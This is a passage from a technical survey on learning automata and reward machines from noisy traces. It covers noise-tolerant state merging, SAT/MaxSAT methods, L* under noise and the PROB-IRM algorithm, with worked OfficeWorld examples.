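Bshouty, Jackson and Tamon (2001), in *Uniform-Distribution Attribute Noise Learnability*, prove that parities are unlearnable under almost any attribute noise, even if the learner knows exactly how the noise works. In the corridor, misreading a single relevant lamp flips the recorded parity. If each lamp is misread 5% of the time, the recorded parity of 20 relevant lamps matches the outcome in 56% of episodes. With 100 relevant lamps, it matches in 50.001%, and the learner would need billions of episodes to distinguish this from chance. Wrong events remove most of the information about the parity, whereas with wrong verdicts a modest number of examples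 still contains enough, and the difficulty is computational.

The impossibility results also apply to automata, because a small automaton can check a conjunction or a parity by reading the attributes in order. Automata can express far more than conjunctions, so the positive results do not extend to them.

Bshouty and colleagues prove that if all inputs are equally likely, pairing an altered input with the original input's verdict gives the same distribution of examples as pairing the original input with the altered input's verdict. A reward-machine learner with faulty detectors gets examples of the first kind, while *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L\* Algorithm in Presence of Noise* uses the second. But coffee is rare in OfficeWorld, so an agent's traces are far from uniformly distributed, and results for one kind of example may not hold for the other.

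The learner's goal matters when comparing these theorems with Quinlan's 1986 experiments, which may seem to conflict with them. In those experiments, which Angluin and Laird cite, wrong verdicts generally did more damage than wrong attributes. Cheraghchi and colleagues point out that predicting outcomes from the noisy data is much easier than recovering the true rule. In the coffee and mail example, the best prediction from the records is the same in both situations, but an agent that has to decide whether to fetch coffee or mail needs to know which situation it is in.

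Cheraghchi and colleagues suggest returning a short list of hypotheses that includes an accurate one, such as a list containing both "coffee" and "mail". They give an efficient algorithm for small conjunctions, assuming the true attributes are at least pairwise independent. For parities and majority votes over many attributes, any such list must be exponentially long.

### Traces gathered by a learning agent

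All the PAC results above assume that examples come independently from one distribution and that error is measured on that same distribution. The distribution of an agent's traces, however, depends on its policy, which changes as it learns.

A machine with a low error on early traces may still be of little use. If an untrained agent succeeds in 4% of its episodes, a machine that never accepts is useless for learning to deliver coffee, yet its error is only 0.04, which satisfies the PAC criterion for ε = 0.1. Requiring an error of at most 0.01 would rule this machine out, but under Angluin and Laird's bound that takes a hundred times as many examples as ε = 0.1, or about 1.3 million at η = 0.2.

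JIRP and ISA have a more serious problem because they store only counterexamples. After they find the correct machine, it disagrees with every new trace they store, even if only 1% of all verdicts are wrong. The argument for choosing the machine with the fewest disagreements then fails, because it requires errors in less than half of the sample. For the argument to apply, a learner should keep all its traces or a random selection of them.

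If the agent follows a fixed policy and the environment resets after each episode, the traces are independent and the theorem applies to that policy. A weaker version holds when the policy changes between episodes. As long as verdict errors are independent of the traces, the expected rate at which a hypothesis disagrees with the verdicts is η plus (1 − 2η) times its error under the current policy. With enough episodes, the machine with the fewest disagreements is nearly correct on average over the policies used so far, but it may still be wrong about situations that only a later policy reaches.

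The agent also has an advantage over a passive learner because it can choose its actions. The two situations with coffee and mail look identical only while the agent keeps behaving the same way. If it can deliberately fetch coffee and leave the mail, it learns from the outcome which one matters, even if the coffee detector is unreliable.

The same is true of parity with wrong verdicts. If the agent can switch the lamps itself, it can turn on one at a time and see whether it succeeds. With 20 lamps and 20% of verdicts wrong, trying each lamp 34 times and taking the majority verdict identifies the whole subset with at least 95% confidence, in 680 episodes. *Randomly Fallible Teachers* attributes a general technique of this kind to Sakakibara (1991), who assumed that errors are independent each time a query is repeated.

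## Automaton-learning algorithms that tolerate noise

Angluin and Laird's bound gives the number of examples a learner needs but no practical way to find the automaton. Most working algorithms build the automaton greedily by merging states, give the search to a solver, or ask queries as L\* does. Researchers have adapted the first two approaches to noisy data, and one group has measured how well the third performs on such data without adaptation.

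### How state merging works

*Interpreting Finite Automata for Sequential Data* (Hammerschmidt, Lin and colleagues, 2016) describes state merging as a search for states with similar futures. The algorithm first builds a prefix tree, with one node for every distinct beginning of a recorded trace. This tree reproduces only the sample. The algorithm then merges pairs of nodes that seem to behave alike. Merging a node with one of its ancestors creates a loop, so the automaton can also process traces outside the sample.

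Three Coffee traces, without their empty labels, are enough to show this:

| Trace | Labels | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {coffee}, {office} | 0, 1 |
| 2 | {office} | 0 |
| 3 | {office}, {coffee}, {office} | 0, 0, 1 |

Entering the office without coffee changes nothing, so the node after the first {office} should merge with the root. Both nodes have an outgoing edge for "coffee". A deterministic automaton can have only one such edge per state, so the two nodes these edges lead to must merge as well. In both, "office" earns a reward of 1, so the merge succeeds, and the resulting automaton has one state without coffee and one with it.

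The classic algorithm, RPNI, permits a merge only if the resulting automaton is consistent with every example (Linard, 2018, *Learning Several Languages from Labeled Strings*). Suppose the last reward in trace 3 is 0, either because the scorer made a mistake or because the coffee detection was false. The same merge would then combine a node where "office" gives a reward of 1 with a node where it gives 0, so RPNI would reject it.

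RPNI then tries to merge the node after {office} with the "coffee in hand" state. The sample doesn't contradict this merge, because no trace contains two office visits in a row. The learned machine therefore gives a reward of 1 to an agent that walks into the office twice without coffee. A larger sample would probably rule out this merge too, and the node would become an unnecessary state.

*Results of the Abbadingo One DFA Learning Competition* (Lang, Pearlmutter and Price, 1998) presents a version of the state-merging algorithm that performs the merges with the most evidence first. This avoids many poorly supported merges, but a single wrong accept/reject label can still block a correct merge.

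State merging doesn't guarantee the smallest automaton, but it is fast. Von Berg and Aichernig (2025), in *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning*, learned automata with well over a thousand states from several hundred thousand traces in a few minutes on an ordinary laptop. AALpy is an open-source Python library for automata learning.

### Merging with a statistical test

The natural remedy is to accept a merge if errors could plausibly explain the conflicts. *On State Merging in Grammatical Inference* (Sebban and Janodet, 2003) does this with RPNI\*, a version of RPNI that replaces the exact test with a statistical comparison of proportions. *Improvement of the State Merging Rule on Noisy Data* (Habrard, Bernard and Sebban, 2003) changed the merging rule for probabilistic automata and obtained larger automata that handled noisy data better. *Boosting Grammatical Inference with Confidence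 Oracles* (Janodet, Nock and colleagues) weights each example by an oracle's confidence in its verdict.

Von Berg and Aichernig include a short noise-tolerant algorithm among their examples, and its test is easy to follow. The user supplies an estimate of the error rate per step. For each proposed merge, the algorithm looks at every state the merge would change. It takes the most frequent output for each input as the correct one and counts all other outputs as mismatches. With $m$ mismatches in $n$ observations and an error rate $e$, it calculates the probability of at least $m$ errors:

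$$P(X \geq m) = \sum_{k=m}^{n} \binom{n}{k} e^k (1-e)^{n-k}.$$

If this probability falls below a threshold, the algorithm rejects the merge. Suppose the merged "coffee in hand" state has 40 recorded office visits, most of which earned 1, and 5% of rewards are wrong:

| Visits that earned 0 | Probability of at least that many errors | Decision at a 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | Merge |
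| 3 | 0.32 | Merge |
| 4 | 0.14 | Merge |
| 5 | 0.048 | Reject |
| 6 | 0.014 | Reject |

The expected number of mismatches is two, so three are unremarkable, but six would be suspicious. When no more merges are possible, the algorithm deletes the less frequent outputs, which leaves a deterministic machine.

This tolerance makes rare states harder to find. If 36 of the 40 visits come from a state where "office" earns 1 and four from another where it earns 0, the test still accepts the merge. RPNI would have needed only one of those four visits to keep the states apart. The problem gets worse as the sample grows, because the algorithm pools its counts over all the states a merge changes. With 1,000 observations and an error rate of 1%, it accepts up to 15 mismatches, even if they all come from the same input in the same state.

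The algorithm also uses the probability as a score and performs the highest-scoring merge first. A merge without mismatches scores 1, even if the sample contains almost no data that could have contradicted it, whereas a correct merge with 37 agreeing visits and three errors scores only 0.32. Von Berg and Aichernig suggest adding a measure of evidence, as Lang and colleagues do, which would address this.

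Von Berg and Aichernig demonstrate the algorithm on a car alarm that should sound when someone opens a locked car. In a faulty version, the alarm has a 10% chance of not registering that a door has closed while the car is locked. From 200 random traces of 10 to 20 steps, with an estimated error rate of 1% and a threshold of 5%, the algorithm learned a model of the alarm without the fault. This is encouraging because the test assumes that errors are spread evenly, while this fault affects only one situation. But the alarm is one small system, and they offer the algorithm as a sketch. Someone modelling the faulty alarm would want the model to include the fault, so the user has to decide beforehand what counts as noise.

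For a reward machine, the inputs are event labels and the outputs are rewards, so the test is designed to handle wrong rewards. A wrong event label sends the rest of the trace down the wrong branch of the tree. Some of these label errors look like wrong rewards, but at a rate very different from the label error rate. The simulated coffee detector at a confidence of 0.8 is wrong on 0.5% of steps, yet one in five of its detections is false. If the agent walks to the office after each of 40 detections, about eight visits will give no reward. At an error rate of 0.5%, the chance of this is less than one in a billion, so the test rejects a correct merge. The learner would need a separate error rate for what follows each event.

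### The 2004 competition

A competition at GECCO 2004, a conference on evolutionary computation, asked entrants to recover an automaton from strings with noisy verdicts. The organisers had flipped 10% of the verdicts at random, according to *Symmetry Breaking Predicates for SAT-based DFA Identification* (Ulyantsev, Zakirzyanov and Shalyto, 2016). *GECCO 2004 Competition Results* (Lucas, 2004) lists Jonatan Gomez as the winner.

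*An Incremental Learning Algorithm for Deterministic Finite Automata using Evolutionary Algorithms*, an undated note by Gomez, describes a program that appears to be his entry. The program keeps a population of 20 automata and changes them by random mutation and recombination. It sorts the training strings by length into 40 groups and starts with the shortest. Once an automaton classifies 80% of the current strings correctly, the program adds the next group. The true automaton agrees with about 90% of the noisy verdicts, so it can meet this target but would fail a requirement of perfect agreement.

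In *Learning deterministic finite automata with a smart state labeling evolutionary algorithm*, Lucas and Reynolds evolve only the automaton's transitions and then work out which states accept. Each state gets the label, accept or reject, that most of the training strings ending there have, so a few flipped labels are outvoted. Ulyantsev and colleagues report that this method clearly outperformed every competition entry. However, a failed evolutionary search does not show whether a suitable automaton exists.

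### Letting a solver flip some verdicts

A SAT solver can settle that question. Ulyantsev and colleagues start from an exact encoding similar to JIRP's, which maps every node of the prefix tree to a state of the automaton. Let $x_{v,i}$ be true if node $v$ maps to state $i$, and $z_i$ be true if state $i$ accepts. For a node with a positive verdict, the exact formula requires $x_{v,i} \rightarrow z_i$. The noisy version adds a variable $f_v$, which is true if the verdict at $v$ may be wrong:

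$$\neg f_v \rightarrow (x_{v,i} \rightarrow z_i).$$

The same exemption applies to negative verdicts. Further clauses allow at most $K$ of the variables $f_v$ to be true. For a given number of states and a given $K$, the solver either finds an automaton or proves that none exists. If $K$ is lowered until no solution remains, the last automaton found would be the one with the fewest disagreements.

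Noise makes the search harder in two ways. First, any of the verdicts could be flipped, and with 200 distinct strings and 20 permitted flips, there are about 10<sup>27</sup> ways to choose which ones. Second, the solver can no longer assign some states before it searches. Without noise, two nodes with opposite verdicts cannot share a state, so nodes that all conflict with one another must occupy different states, and the solver can assign those states in advance. It cannot do this when any verdict may be wrong, because two nodes with opposite verdicts might then share a state.

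Ulyantsev and colleagues recover some of the lost speed by ruling out duplicate automata that differ only in how their states are numbered. In an eight-state automaton with a fixed start state, the other seven states can be numbered in 5,040 ways. Extra clauses force the solver to number states in the order in which a systematic search from the start state reaches them, so only one numbering remains. With these clauses, the method outperformed Lucas and Reynolds's evolutionary algorithm when the automaton, the noise level and the number of strings were all small.

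$K$ must be chosen carefully when successes are rare. If only 4% of traces succeed and $K$ allows 5% of the verdicts to be wrong, the solver can treat every success as an error, and a search for the smallest automaton will return one that never accepts. Separate error limits for successes and failures would prevent this.

Using a MaxSAT solver is more flexible. The solver satisfies every hard clause and as many soft clauses as possible. If the hard clauses describe a well-formed model and the soft clauses describe the recorded verdicts, the solver finds the smallest number of errors for each model size.

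Gaglione, Neider, Roy, Topcu and Xu apply MaxSAT to temporal formulas in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data* (2021). Their formulas belong to linear temporal logic over finite traces, which adds operators such as "eventually" and "always" to ordinary logic. In this logic, the order of events in the Coffee task is

$$\mathbf{F}(\text{coffee} \wedge \mathbf{F}\,\text{office}),$$

where $\mathbf{F}$ means "eventually". Such a formula can be easier to read than an automaton, but the logic cannot express everything an automaton can, such as whether a button has been pressed an even number of times.

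MaxSAT-flie and MaxSAT-DT both take a threshold κ for the share of traces that the result may misclassify. Gaglione and colleagues compare the two at κ = 0.05, and compare MaxSAT-flie with an older method, SAT-flie, at κ = 0.10. Another older method, SAT-DT, timed out on many samples, especially in the benchmark with 5% noise, which resembles JIRP's failure with random rewards. Gaglione and colleagues propose extending their approach to other models that SAT solvers already learn, and JIRP's reward machines fit that description. ILASP's finite penalties, which ISA does not use, would also let a reward-machine learner accept some misclassified traces.

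### Asking queries of a noisy device

L\* chooses its own examples, but it treats every answer as correct. *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L* Algorithm in Presence of Noise* measures what happens when some answers are wrong. The researchers generated random automata, added noise to each, and let an optimised version of L\* query the noisy device. They then checked whether the learned automaton was closer to the original than the noisy device was. The distance between two devices is the probability that they classify a random word differently, and the information gain is

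$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{distance from original to noisy device}}{\text{distance from original to learned automaton}}.$$

A gain above 1 means learning removed some of the noise. In the extended version of the study, the automata had 20 to 60 states and alphabets of 3 to 20 letters, and the random words averaged 99 letters in length.

The experiments used 50 automata with flipped verdicts (output noise), 45 with altered letters (input noise), and another 160 with a structured error. The structured error comes from a device that involves no chance once it is built. The device adds a fixed integer to a counter for each letter, and it accepts every word whose total is zero or less, as well as every word the original automaton accepts.

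| Noise | Words the noisy device gets wrong | Words the learned automaton gets wrong | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1% | 12.6% | 0.07 |
| Output | 0.25% | 0.33% | 0.75 |
| Output | 0.15% | 0.03% | 5.5 |
| Output | 0.1% | 0.006% | 16 |
| Input | 0.38% | 1.3% | 0.30 |
| Input | 0.12% | 0.03% | 4.1 |
| Input | 0.08% | 0.002% | 40 |
| Counter | 1.2% | 2.6% | 0.48 |
| Counter | 0.14% | 0.21% | 0.68 |
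| Counter | 0.025% | 0.035% | 0.71 |

The extended version puts the threshold for output noise at around 0.0025, but the gain there is still below 1, so the original paper's range of 0.0015 to 0.0025 is more accurate. Both figures are very low. When one verdict in a hundred is wrong, the learned automaton makes about twelve times as many errors as the device it learned from.

The stopping rule helps explain this. The algorithm has no teacher to confirm a hypothesis, so it tests the hypothesis on random words and looks for a disagreement. By the study's formula, a hypothesis reached after 40 rounds is tested on about 6,700 words. Even if only 0.1% of the verdicts are wrong, about seven of these words will contradict a perfect automaton. The algorithm responds to each contradiction by adding a state, so it rarely stops before the limit of 250 rounds, and the final automaton is on average about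 twice as large as the original. Repeating a query and taking a majority vote would not help, because the device stores its answer and gives the same one each time.

The learner fails to remove the counter error at any level, even 0.025%, though it removes nearly all random output noise at a much higher level. The learned automaton is also closer to the noisy device than to the original, so the learner seems to reproduce the error instead of removing it. It reproduces the error imperfectly because no finite automaton can keep an unbounded count. When the device is wrong on 1.2% of words, the learned automaton disagrees with the device on 2.1%.

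The researchers conclude that L\* copes better with noise that has less structure. They prove that flipping verdicts at random almost surely produces a language that no computer program can enumerate, so the learner has no rule to find in the errors. The counter's errors follow a rule that additional states can partly capture.

### What this suggests for faulty detectors

A camera that always mistakes the same potted plant for a coffee machine makes structured errors. A reward-machine learner would probably build such an error into the machine if the labels distinguished false detections from real ones. If the plant stands at location B, for example, false detections have the label {B, coffee} and real ones {coffee}. The learner can then fit every trace with a machine that ignores coffee detections at B. The study offers only a cautious analogy for this behavior, because it did not test detectors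 and its noisy inputs pair words and verdicts differently from a misfiring detector.

That machine may be what the agent needs, because it predicts the right rewards from the labels the camera actually produces. It becomes wrong when someone moves the plant, replaces the camera or puts the coffee machine at B. Training on several maps with the plant in different places would expose the false rule.

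If no label identifies the plant, the learner has no rule to imitate, but a statistical test that assumes an average error rate still gives wrong results. If a third of 40 coffee detections came from the plant, von Berg and Aichernig's test would reject correct merges with its error rate set to 5%. Raising the rate to a third would make the test accept as many as 18 mismatches in 40 observations, and it could hardly distinguish any two states.

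## Inferring a reward machine while allowing some traces to be wrong

ISA fails under noise because it requires its solver, ILASP, to explain every trace. PROB-IRM, which Parać and colleagues introduced in 2024 and Parac and colleagues extended in 2026, also uses ILASP but allows some traces to go unexplained. It looks for the machine that minimizes the sum of the machine's size and a penalty for each unexplained trace.

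### Penalties instead of strict consistency

The objective comes from Law, Russo and Broda (2018), in *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples*. A hypothesis $H$ is a set of rules, and its score is

$$S(H) = \text{length}(H) + \sum_{e \text{ not covered by } H} \text{penalty}(e).$$

ILASP returns a hypothesis with the lowest score. A hypothesis must cover every example with an infinite penalty, so ISA's task is the special case in which every penalty is infinite. If the same example occurs twice, a hypothesis that does not cover it incurs the penalty twice. *The ILASP system for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs* (2020) adds that covering every example may be undesirable even when possible, because some rules may then describe only the errors.

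ILASP's hypotheses are answer set programs, which consist of if-then rules. The rule "a if b" derives a whenever b holds, and "a if not b" derives a whenever the program cannot derive b.

Parac and colleagues illustrate the effect of penalties with a task that has only two examples. The learner already knows the rule "b if c". In the first example c is true, and the program must derive a. In the second c is absent, and the program must not derive a. The last column of this table adds a case that they do not discuss:

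| Hypothesis | Length | Example missed | Score with infinite penalties | Score with penalties of 1 | Score with penalties of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 0 | First | ∞ | 1 | 3 |
| a | 1 | Second | ∞ | 2 | 4 |
| a if b | 2 | None | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With infinite penalties, the learner must choose "a if b". With penalties of 1, it learns no rule and drops the first example. Nothing in the task suggests that this example is wrong, and the learner drops it only because the penalty of 1 is less than the rule's length of 2. If each example occurred three times, dropping all three copies of the first would add a penalty of 3, so the learner would choose the rule. The learner therefore cannot distinguish a true event that occurs once from an error that occurs once.

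Law and colleagues tested the objective on two synthetic tasks, learning which graphs are Hamiltonian and learning preferences between journeys. Accuracy stayed well above 90% with 20% of the examples labelled incorrectly. However, the errors were in the examples' labels rather than in events. To handle wrong events, PROB-IRM must first turn each noisy trace into examples that ILASP can use.

### Sampling grounded traces

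A noisy trace gives a probability for each event, but ILASP needs definite facts, such as "coffee at step 3". One method used in other domains sets every event to its more likely value and combines the probabilities into a single weight for the whole example. Parać and colleagues found this method too restrictive because it keeps only the most likely version of the trace.

With the 0.99 detectors from the earlier example, a coffee detection is real with probability 0.65 and an office detection with probability 0.48. In the most likely version of a successful delivery, the agent therefore finds coffee but never reaches the office. The learner would see only this version, in which the episode succeeds without an office visit.

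PROB-IRM samples instead. For each event at each step, it draws true or false with the given probability, and it repeats this ten times for every noisy trace. Ignoring the tiny probabilities on steps without a detection, the delivery produces these grounded traces:

| Events in the grounded trace | Probability |
|---|---|
| Coffee, then office | 0.31 |
| Coffee only | 0.34 |
| Office only | 0.17 |
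| None | 0.18 |

About three of the ten samples are right. If the coffee detection has a confidence of 0.8 and the office detector is perfect, about eight are right, and the other two are errors that sampling introduced into a correctly detected episode. A false coffee detection with the same confidence yields about eight wrong samples and two right ones. Sampling leaves the errors in the data but also gives the learner alternatives to them.

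PROB-IRM then compresses each grounded trace, as ISA does. It also stores the beginnings of goal and dead-end traces as incomplete traces, since the episode was still running at those points. For example, a delivery with the labels {coffee}, {office} also yields the incomplete trace {coffee}, which is evidence against any machine that accepts as soon as the agent has coffee.

For a goal trace, the machine must also not enter $u_A$ before the last label. Suppose an agent visits the office, fetches coffee and returns to the office. A machine that accepts any office visit does not explain this trace, because it reaches $u_A$ on the first visit.

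### Weighting the examples

After merging identical traces with the same outcome, PROB-IRM gives each remaining example the penalty

$$e_{\text{pen}} = \frac{1}{n_c}\left(k_{\tilde\lambda} + w\, k_{RM}\right).$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of examples in the trace's class (goal, dead-end or incomplete), and $k_{\tilde\lambda}$ is the number of times the trace appeared in the samples. $k_{RM}$ is the number of copies of the trace that PROB-IRM generated from its current machine, and $w$, set to 0.25, reduces their influence. At the start, PROB-IRM has no machine to generate traces from, so $k_{RM} = 0$.

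Suppose that of the agent's first ten episodes, two end in a delivery, three end with a broken decoration and five run out of time. In each of those five, the agent went to the office without coffee, and in one of them it did so after a false coffee detection. The coffee detector has a confidence of 0.8, the other detectors are perfect, and the samples occur exactly in proportion to their probabilities.

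| Grounded trace | Class | Count | $n_c$ | Penalty | Scaled penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {coffee}, {office} | Goal | 16 | 20 | 0.80 | 853 |
| {office} | Goal | 4 | 20 | 0.20 | 213 |
| {decoration} | Dead-end | 30 | 30 | 1.00 | 1,067 |
| {office} | Incomplete | 42 | 66 | 0.64 | 679 |
| {coffee} | Incomplete | 16 | 66 | 0.24 | 259 |
| {coffee}, {office} | Incomplete | 8 | 66 | 0.12 | 129 |

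The last column scales the penalties to add up to 3,200, the budget Parac and colleagues use. The table takes $n_c$ to be the number of traces before merging. The 2026 article does not specify this, but the 2024 version reweights the classes before it merges duplicates.

The sequence {coffee}, {office} appears both as a success and as an incomplete trace, and so does {office} alone. A learner that requires exact consistency would therefore find no machine, but PROB-IRM can compare penalties. A machine that requires coffee before the office misclassifies the successes without coffee and the incomplete traces with it, for a total penalty of 213 + 129 = 342. A machine that accepts any office visit misclassifies both kinds of incomplete trace that end at the office, for a total of 679 + 129 = 808. In an experiment on the trade-off between size and fit, Parac and colleagues set the length of an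 edge to 2 and of each condition on it to 1. With those values, the two machines have lengths of 10 and 7, and adding these to the penalties gives scores of 352 and 815. Ten episodes are enough to reject the machine that ignores coffee, but too few to rule out every other alternative.

Successes are rare while the agent is untrained, so without the class weights a learner could do well by ignoring them. Law and colleagues raise the penalties of a rare class for the same reason. In the example, the two deliveries carry a third of the total penalty, and would still do so if they were the only successes in 200 episodes.

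### The penalty budget

In the original objective, each copy of an example adds to the penalty for missing it, so the penalty for missing a recurring trace eventually exceeds the penalty for adding a rule. PROB-IRM keeps the total penalty across all examples constant, so each trace's penalty depends only on its share of the examples. Collecting more of the same data therefore does not raise the penalty for missing a rare trace.

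With a budget of 3,200, each class has a total penalty of about 1,067. An edge with three conditions adds a penalty of 5, so it is worth adding if it explains an extra 0.5% of the goal samples. With a budget of 100, it would have to explain an extra 15%. But the same thresholds apply to errors, so with the larger budget, an edge is also worth adding for a false pattern that makes up 1% of the goal samples and does not conflict with anything more common.

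To keep the learning problem small, PROB-IRM also discards every example with a penalty below 2. With 1,067 samples per class, this removes any trace that makes up less than about one in 530 samples. Most of these traces will be sampling accidents, but a rare, valid route to the goal can also be discarded before it reaches ILASP.

Parac and colleagues construct a noise-free case in which the learner drops a true route. The agent succeeds by visiting either A or B. The budget is 10, and each edge uses 6 of it.

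1. The agent reaches A. This trace has a penalty of 10, so the learner adds an edge for A.
2. The agent reaches B. Each trace now has a penalty of 5. An edge for B would cost 6, so the learner leaves the new trace unexplained.
3. The agent reaches B again. The penalties are now about 3 for A and 7 for B, so the learner replaces the edge for A with one for B.
4. Once visits to A are sufficiently more common again, the learner switches back.

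The correct machine has two edges and always costs 12. A machine with only the edge for the more common route costs at most 11, so the correct machine never wins, however many traces the agent collects. (When the routes are equally common, a machine with no edges at all would cost only 10, which the article does not mention.)

This cycle can continue forever, but each switch requires the route missing from the current machine to become about 22% more common than the other. The tenth machine comes after 34 traces and the hundredth after about 2.8 billion. Parac and colleagues conclude that endless cycling is unlikely in practice, especially since a trained agent's behaviour varies little. But as the cycling slows, the agent spends longer with each machine, which recognises only one route. This does little harm if both routes are easy, since the agent can still succeed by the one it knows,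 but it matters more if the other route is much shorter on some maps.

A budget of 3,200 would be more than enough for the second edge, but another default setting, which allows at most one edge between any two states, would still rule out the correct machine. All the conditions on an edge must hold at the same time, so a task with two alternative final events needs two edges from $u_0$ to $u_A$.

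### A fixed number of states

ISA adds a state only when no smaller machine fits. This does not work with finite penalties, because even a machine without edges has a finite score and so counts as fitting. The search would stop at the smallest size and treat whatever did not fit as noise.

PROB-IRM therefore allows ten states from the start, and ILASP determines how many to use. Unused states add nothing to the score. The limit in *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* is instead meant to stop an exact-consistency search that might otherwise never end.

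A high limit on the number of states makes the search larger. If the ten states include $u_A$ and $u_R$, as the article's definition implies, there are 8 × 9 = 72 possible edges. Each can require any of OfficeWorld's eight events to be present or absent, so ILASP chooses from 72 edges and 1,152 conditions. Extra constraints make it use the lowest-numbered states first, which rules out many machines that differ only in their state names.

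Finite penalties also make one of ILASP's main shortcuts less effective. An earlier version starts with no examples and adds one only when its current hypothesis fails to cover it. Without noise, a handful of examples is often enough. Law and colleagues explain that when penalties are finite, the solver may have to add many similar examples before their combined penalty outweighs that of adding another rule. Their newer version, ILASP3, reduces this problem by finding which other examples a hypothesis must miss if it misses a given one, so it can count their penalties together.

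### Traces generated from the current machine

As the agent improves, its episodes become more alike. Suppose that after the ten episodes in the table, the agent learns the correct machine and makes 100 deliveries in a row. With a confidence of 0.8, these deliveries add 800 samples of {coffee}, {office} and 200 of {office} to the goal class. The beginnings of these samples add 800 copies of {coffee} to the incomplete class.

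| Trace | Penalty after 10 episodes | Penalty after 110 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| {office}, goal | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| {office}, incomplete | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| {coffee}, {office}, incomplete | 0.12 | 0.01 |

The machine that requires coffee now has a total penalty of 0.21, and the machine that accepts any office visit has 0.06. The evidence against the wrong machine came from visits to the office without coffee, which the trained agent no longer makes. If PROB-IRM relearned the machine now, it would select the wrong one.

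An exact-consistency learner does not have this problem, since a single stored visit without coffee rules out the wrong machine for good. PROB-IRM's remedy is to generate extra examples from the machine it already has:

1. List every path from $u_0$ to $u_A$ or $u_R$.
2. Take every subsequence of the conditions along each path.
3. Turn each subsequence into a trace with as few events as possible, and let the current machine determine its outcome.

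The path "coffee, then office" gives the goal trace {coffee}, {office} and the incomplete traces {coffee} and {office}. The incomplete trace {office} is the one the agent has stopped producing. A path with *n* edges has $2^n - 1$ non-empty subsequences, so a four-edge path, as in VisitABCD, gives 15 traces.

The weight of 0.25 sensibly limits the effect of these traces, since a wrong machine generates wrong ones, but it also makes the protection weak. According to the pseudocode, PROB-IRM generates one set per episode, compared with ten samples from the episode itself. After 100 deliveries, the weighted count of the incomplete trace {office} has risen by 100 × 0.25 = 25, from 42 to 67. This raises its penalty from 0.05 to between 0.06 and 0.08, depending on whether $n_c$ includes the generated traces. The penalty for missing the false {office} successes is still at least 0.18, so the wrong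 machine still scores better. At this level of noise, PROB-IRM keeps the correct machine mainly because nothing triggers relearning.

### When to relearn

A single contradiction does not justify relearning, because it may come from a detector error. PROB-IRM instead measures how well its final belief over the machine's states predicts the outcomes of many episodes. The belief in $u_A$ is the predicted probability of success, the belief in $u_R$ is that of a dead end, and the rest is that of an incomplete episode. The error is the cross-entropy between this prediction and the known outcome. Since exactly one outcome occurred, it reduces to

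$$\text{error} = -\ln P(\text{the outcome that occurred}).$$

| What happened | Final belief in $u_A$ | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery, coffee detected | 0.80 | Success | 0.22 |
| Delivery, coffee missed | 0.01 | Success | 4.61 |
| Machine accepts an office visit without coffee | 0.95 | Incomplete | 3.00 |

PROB-IRM considers relearning when the average error since the last attempt exceeds 0.6. An average of 0.6 corresponds to a typical probability of 55% for the outcome that occurred. (The 2024 pseudocode has the inequality the wrong way round and relearns when the average is below the threshold.)

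If the detector misses the coffee in one of 20 deliveries, the average is 0.44 and PROB-IRM keeps its machine. If it misses two, the average is 0.66. A machine that accepts any office visit should fail the test quickly, because an agent trained on it walks straight to the office, so nearly every episode has an error of about 3.

With perfect detectors, the test works much like ISA's. A machine that contradicts the outcome gives it zero probability, so the error is infinite unless the program caps it. The initial machine has no edges and never predicts success, so the first success or dead end also produces this error.

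A correct machine can fail the test too. If a task requires three events in sequence and the agent detects each with 0.8 confidence, its final belief in $u_A$ is about 0.51 even when everything goes well. The error is then 0.67 per success, above the threshold.

Parac and colleagues add two safeguards. After relearning, PROB-IRM must wait a minimum number of episodes before relearning again, so that the new machine has time to influence the agent's behaviour. It also replaces its current machine only if the new one has a better (lower) score. ILASP finds the machine with the lowest score, and the current machine is one of its candidates, so the new machine can never score worse on the same examples. The rule therefore mostly prevents PROB-IRM from discarding a trained policy for a machine that is only as good.

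The second safeguard would not have helped after the 100 deliveries, because the wrong machine had the better score. The average error would have helped, because it was only 0.22 per delivery. But after a long run of good episodes, the average responds slowly to a real change. After 1,000 deliveries with an error of 0.22, it would take 158 episodes with an error of 3 to raise the average above 0.6.

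### If the detector probabilities are wrong

PROB-IRM uses the detector probabilities both to sample traces and to update its belief, so a mistake in them affects both steps.

If the probabilities are too low, the samples leave out real events more often than they should. This can happen when the agent improves, because the prior stays fixed while visits to the coffee machine become more common. In the earlier example, where the fixed prior gave 65% instead of 92%, PROB-IRM would leave out the coffee in 35% of its samples instead of 8%, creating many more false successes of the kind that favoured the wrong machine.

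If the probabilities are too high, false detections appear in nearly every sample, much as they do in ISA. Because of the penalties, a larger number of correct traces can still outweigh the false detections.

Repeated readings can distort the samples even if each probability is right. PROB-IRM draws the labels for each step separately, so if the agent spends three steps beside the potted plant from the earlier example, 96% of the samples contain at least one coffee. Compression merges neighbouring detections but does not correct this percentage.

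The label revision in *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* also needs the sensor's error rates, although according to the paper, an agent without them could use observed frequencies instead.

### If the recorded outcomes are wrong

PROB-IRM samples a trace's events but treats its outcome as certain. Experiments by Law and colleagues suggest that ILASP's objective can tolerate wrong outcome labels. The class weights and the relearning test are more vulnerable to them.

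Suppose 40 of 1,000 episodes succeed, the rest run out of time, and the scorer swaps the two outcomes in 5% of cases. The records then contain 38 real successes and 48 false ones. The goal class has the same total penalty however few traces it contains, so the false successes account for 56% of it. They may do limited damage if their event sequences vary widely while the real successes all show coffee followed by the office. But if most of the failed episodes look alike, the false successes will mostly share one trace and could change the machine.

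Wrong verdicts also raise the average error of a correct machine. If the agent predicts each outcome with 99% confidence, every wrong verdict adds an error of 4.6. Once about 13% of verdicts are wrong, the average exceeds 0.6 even though the machine needs no revision. A learner given the scorer's error rate could sample the verdict as well as the events, but Parac and colleagues do not try this.

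### If the rewards are not 1, −1 and 0

PROB-IRM assumes a reward of 1 for success, −1 for a dead end and 0 for anything else. ILASP therefore only has to learn which traces end in success, a dead end or neither. It is not given the rewards, so random variation in their size cannot affect the machine's structure.

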